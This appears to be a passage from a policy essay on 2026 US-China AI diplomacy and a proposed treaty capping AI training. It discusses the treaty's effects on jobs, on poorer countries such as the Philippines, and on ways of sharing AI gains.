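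On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and was "not going to stifle growth", which is close to the reasoning in the first payoff table. The same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for work towards "the responsible pacing of AI", as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Amodei and Sam Altman went to the UN that week to ask for international oversight, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

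Trump also wants to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which makes his agreements with China easy to misread. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government called the same talks an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The talks therefore cover AI in general, and neither government has agreed to ban superintelligence in the sense the Statement's signatories mean. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Xi did call for AI to remain "under human control", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

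In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They did not commit to slowing development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

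Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think those restrictions will test the improvement in relations. An incident channel resembles the early, undemanding steps that Scher and colleagues would start with, but it could just as easily help two competitors race more safely.

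### What a treaty would do for jobs and dignity

A treaty written for safety could protect more work than a law that bans only what the Statement calls superintelligence. Scher and colleagues put their cap far below superintelligence because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. They want progress to stop before machines can match people at every cognitive task and automate AI research. If it stopped there, people would probably keep some essential work, and with it some bargaining power. They also would not have to live with machines that surpassed everyone.

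But members could keep using the models they already had, so workers would be much better off with an early treaty than a late one. The best AI systems can already complete several times as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as they could when Scher and colleagues published their draft. If governments waited until somebody had built System A, the cheap remote worker, the treaty would let members keep using it permanently. Engineers could also keep designing software and robots for particular jobs.

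Unemployment is only an optional condition for lifting the ban, and the draft contains no way of judging whether it has been met. Negotiators could make the condition binding, for example by requiring every member to give its citizens a share in the machines before the ban is lifted. But either the United States or China could then use its veto to keep the ban in force for ever, by refusing to agree that the others had done enough.

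States could cooperate on direct remedies instead. The founders of the International Labour Organization argued in 1919 that a country which treated its workers badly made it harder for others to treat theirs well. Taxing automation raises a similar problem, since companies can move their profits to wherever taxes are lowest. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent to reduce this problem. The United States later won exemptions for its own multinationals, which is discouraging because many of the largest AI companies are American.

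Agreement has come more easily on who should make life-and-death decisions. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This bears on the argument that a person facing death deserves a human decision-maker, and it does not require limiting how intelligent machines become. However, "involved" could mean only that an officer approves a list of targets he has no time to check. Pope Leo XIV has called for international institutions to put principles like this into practice.

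### Countries left outside

Superintelligence would threaten poorer countries in a way that remedies in rich countries would not fix. Call centres and similar services employ nearly two million people in the Philippines. If an American company's machines took over their work, the American government could tax the company and pay the money to Americans, but Filipinos would have no claim to the money and no vote in American elections. The premise that no milder measure would work as well as a ban is therefore much easier to defend for Filipinos than for Americans.

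The draft treaty could create a different injustice. American and Chinese companies own most of the models trained above 10^24 operations and could keep selling access to them. A company in Kenya or Brazil could not train a competing model, because the cap would apply to all new training. Limits on chip production could make the gap harder to close, and the United States and China would each have a veto over any change. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members.

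The Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, which promised to work towards disarmament but still have their weapons. India has always refused to sign because it considers the treaty discriminatory. A ban on superintelligence would at least bind the most powerful countries too. Scher and colleagues fear that without a ban, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, leaving nearly everyone else, in rich and poor countries alike, without power.

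There are several ways to share the gains. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and members later set up a fund to help them pay. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Giving away 10 per cent of $2 trillion in annual profits would provide $25 a year for each person in the world, or $200 for each of the poorest billion. These payments would help very poor families substantially but could not replace most people's wages.

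China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships may give these countries cheaper access to AI, but could also leave them dependent on Chinese suppliers.

Poorer countries would have most influence before a treaty was signed. A single country that stayed outside could host the data centre that defeated the ban, so each government could demand a share of the gains in return for signing. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to persuade most countries to join, and propose sanctions against those that refuse. A government that joined only to avoid sanctions would have little reason to look hard for hidden chips.
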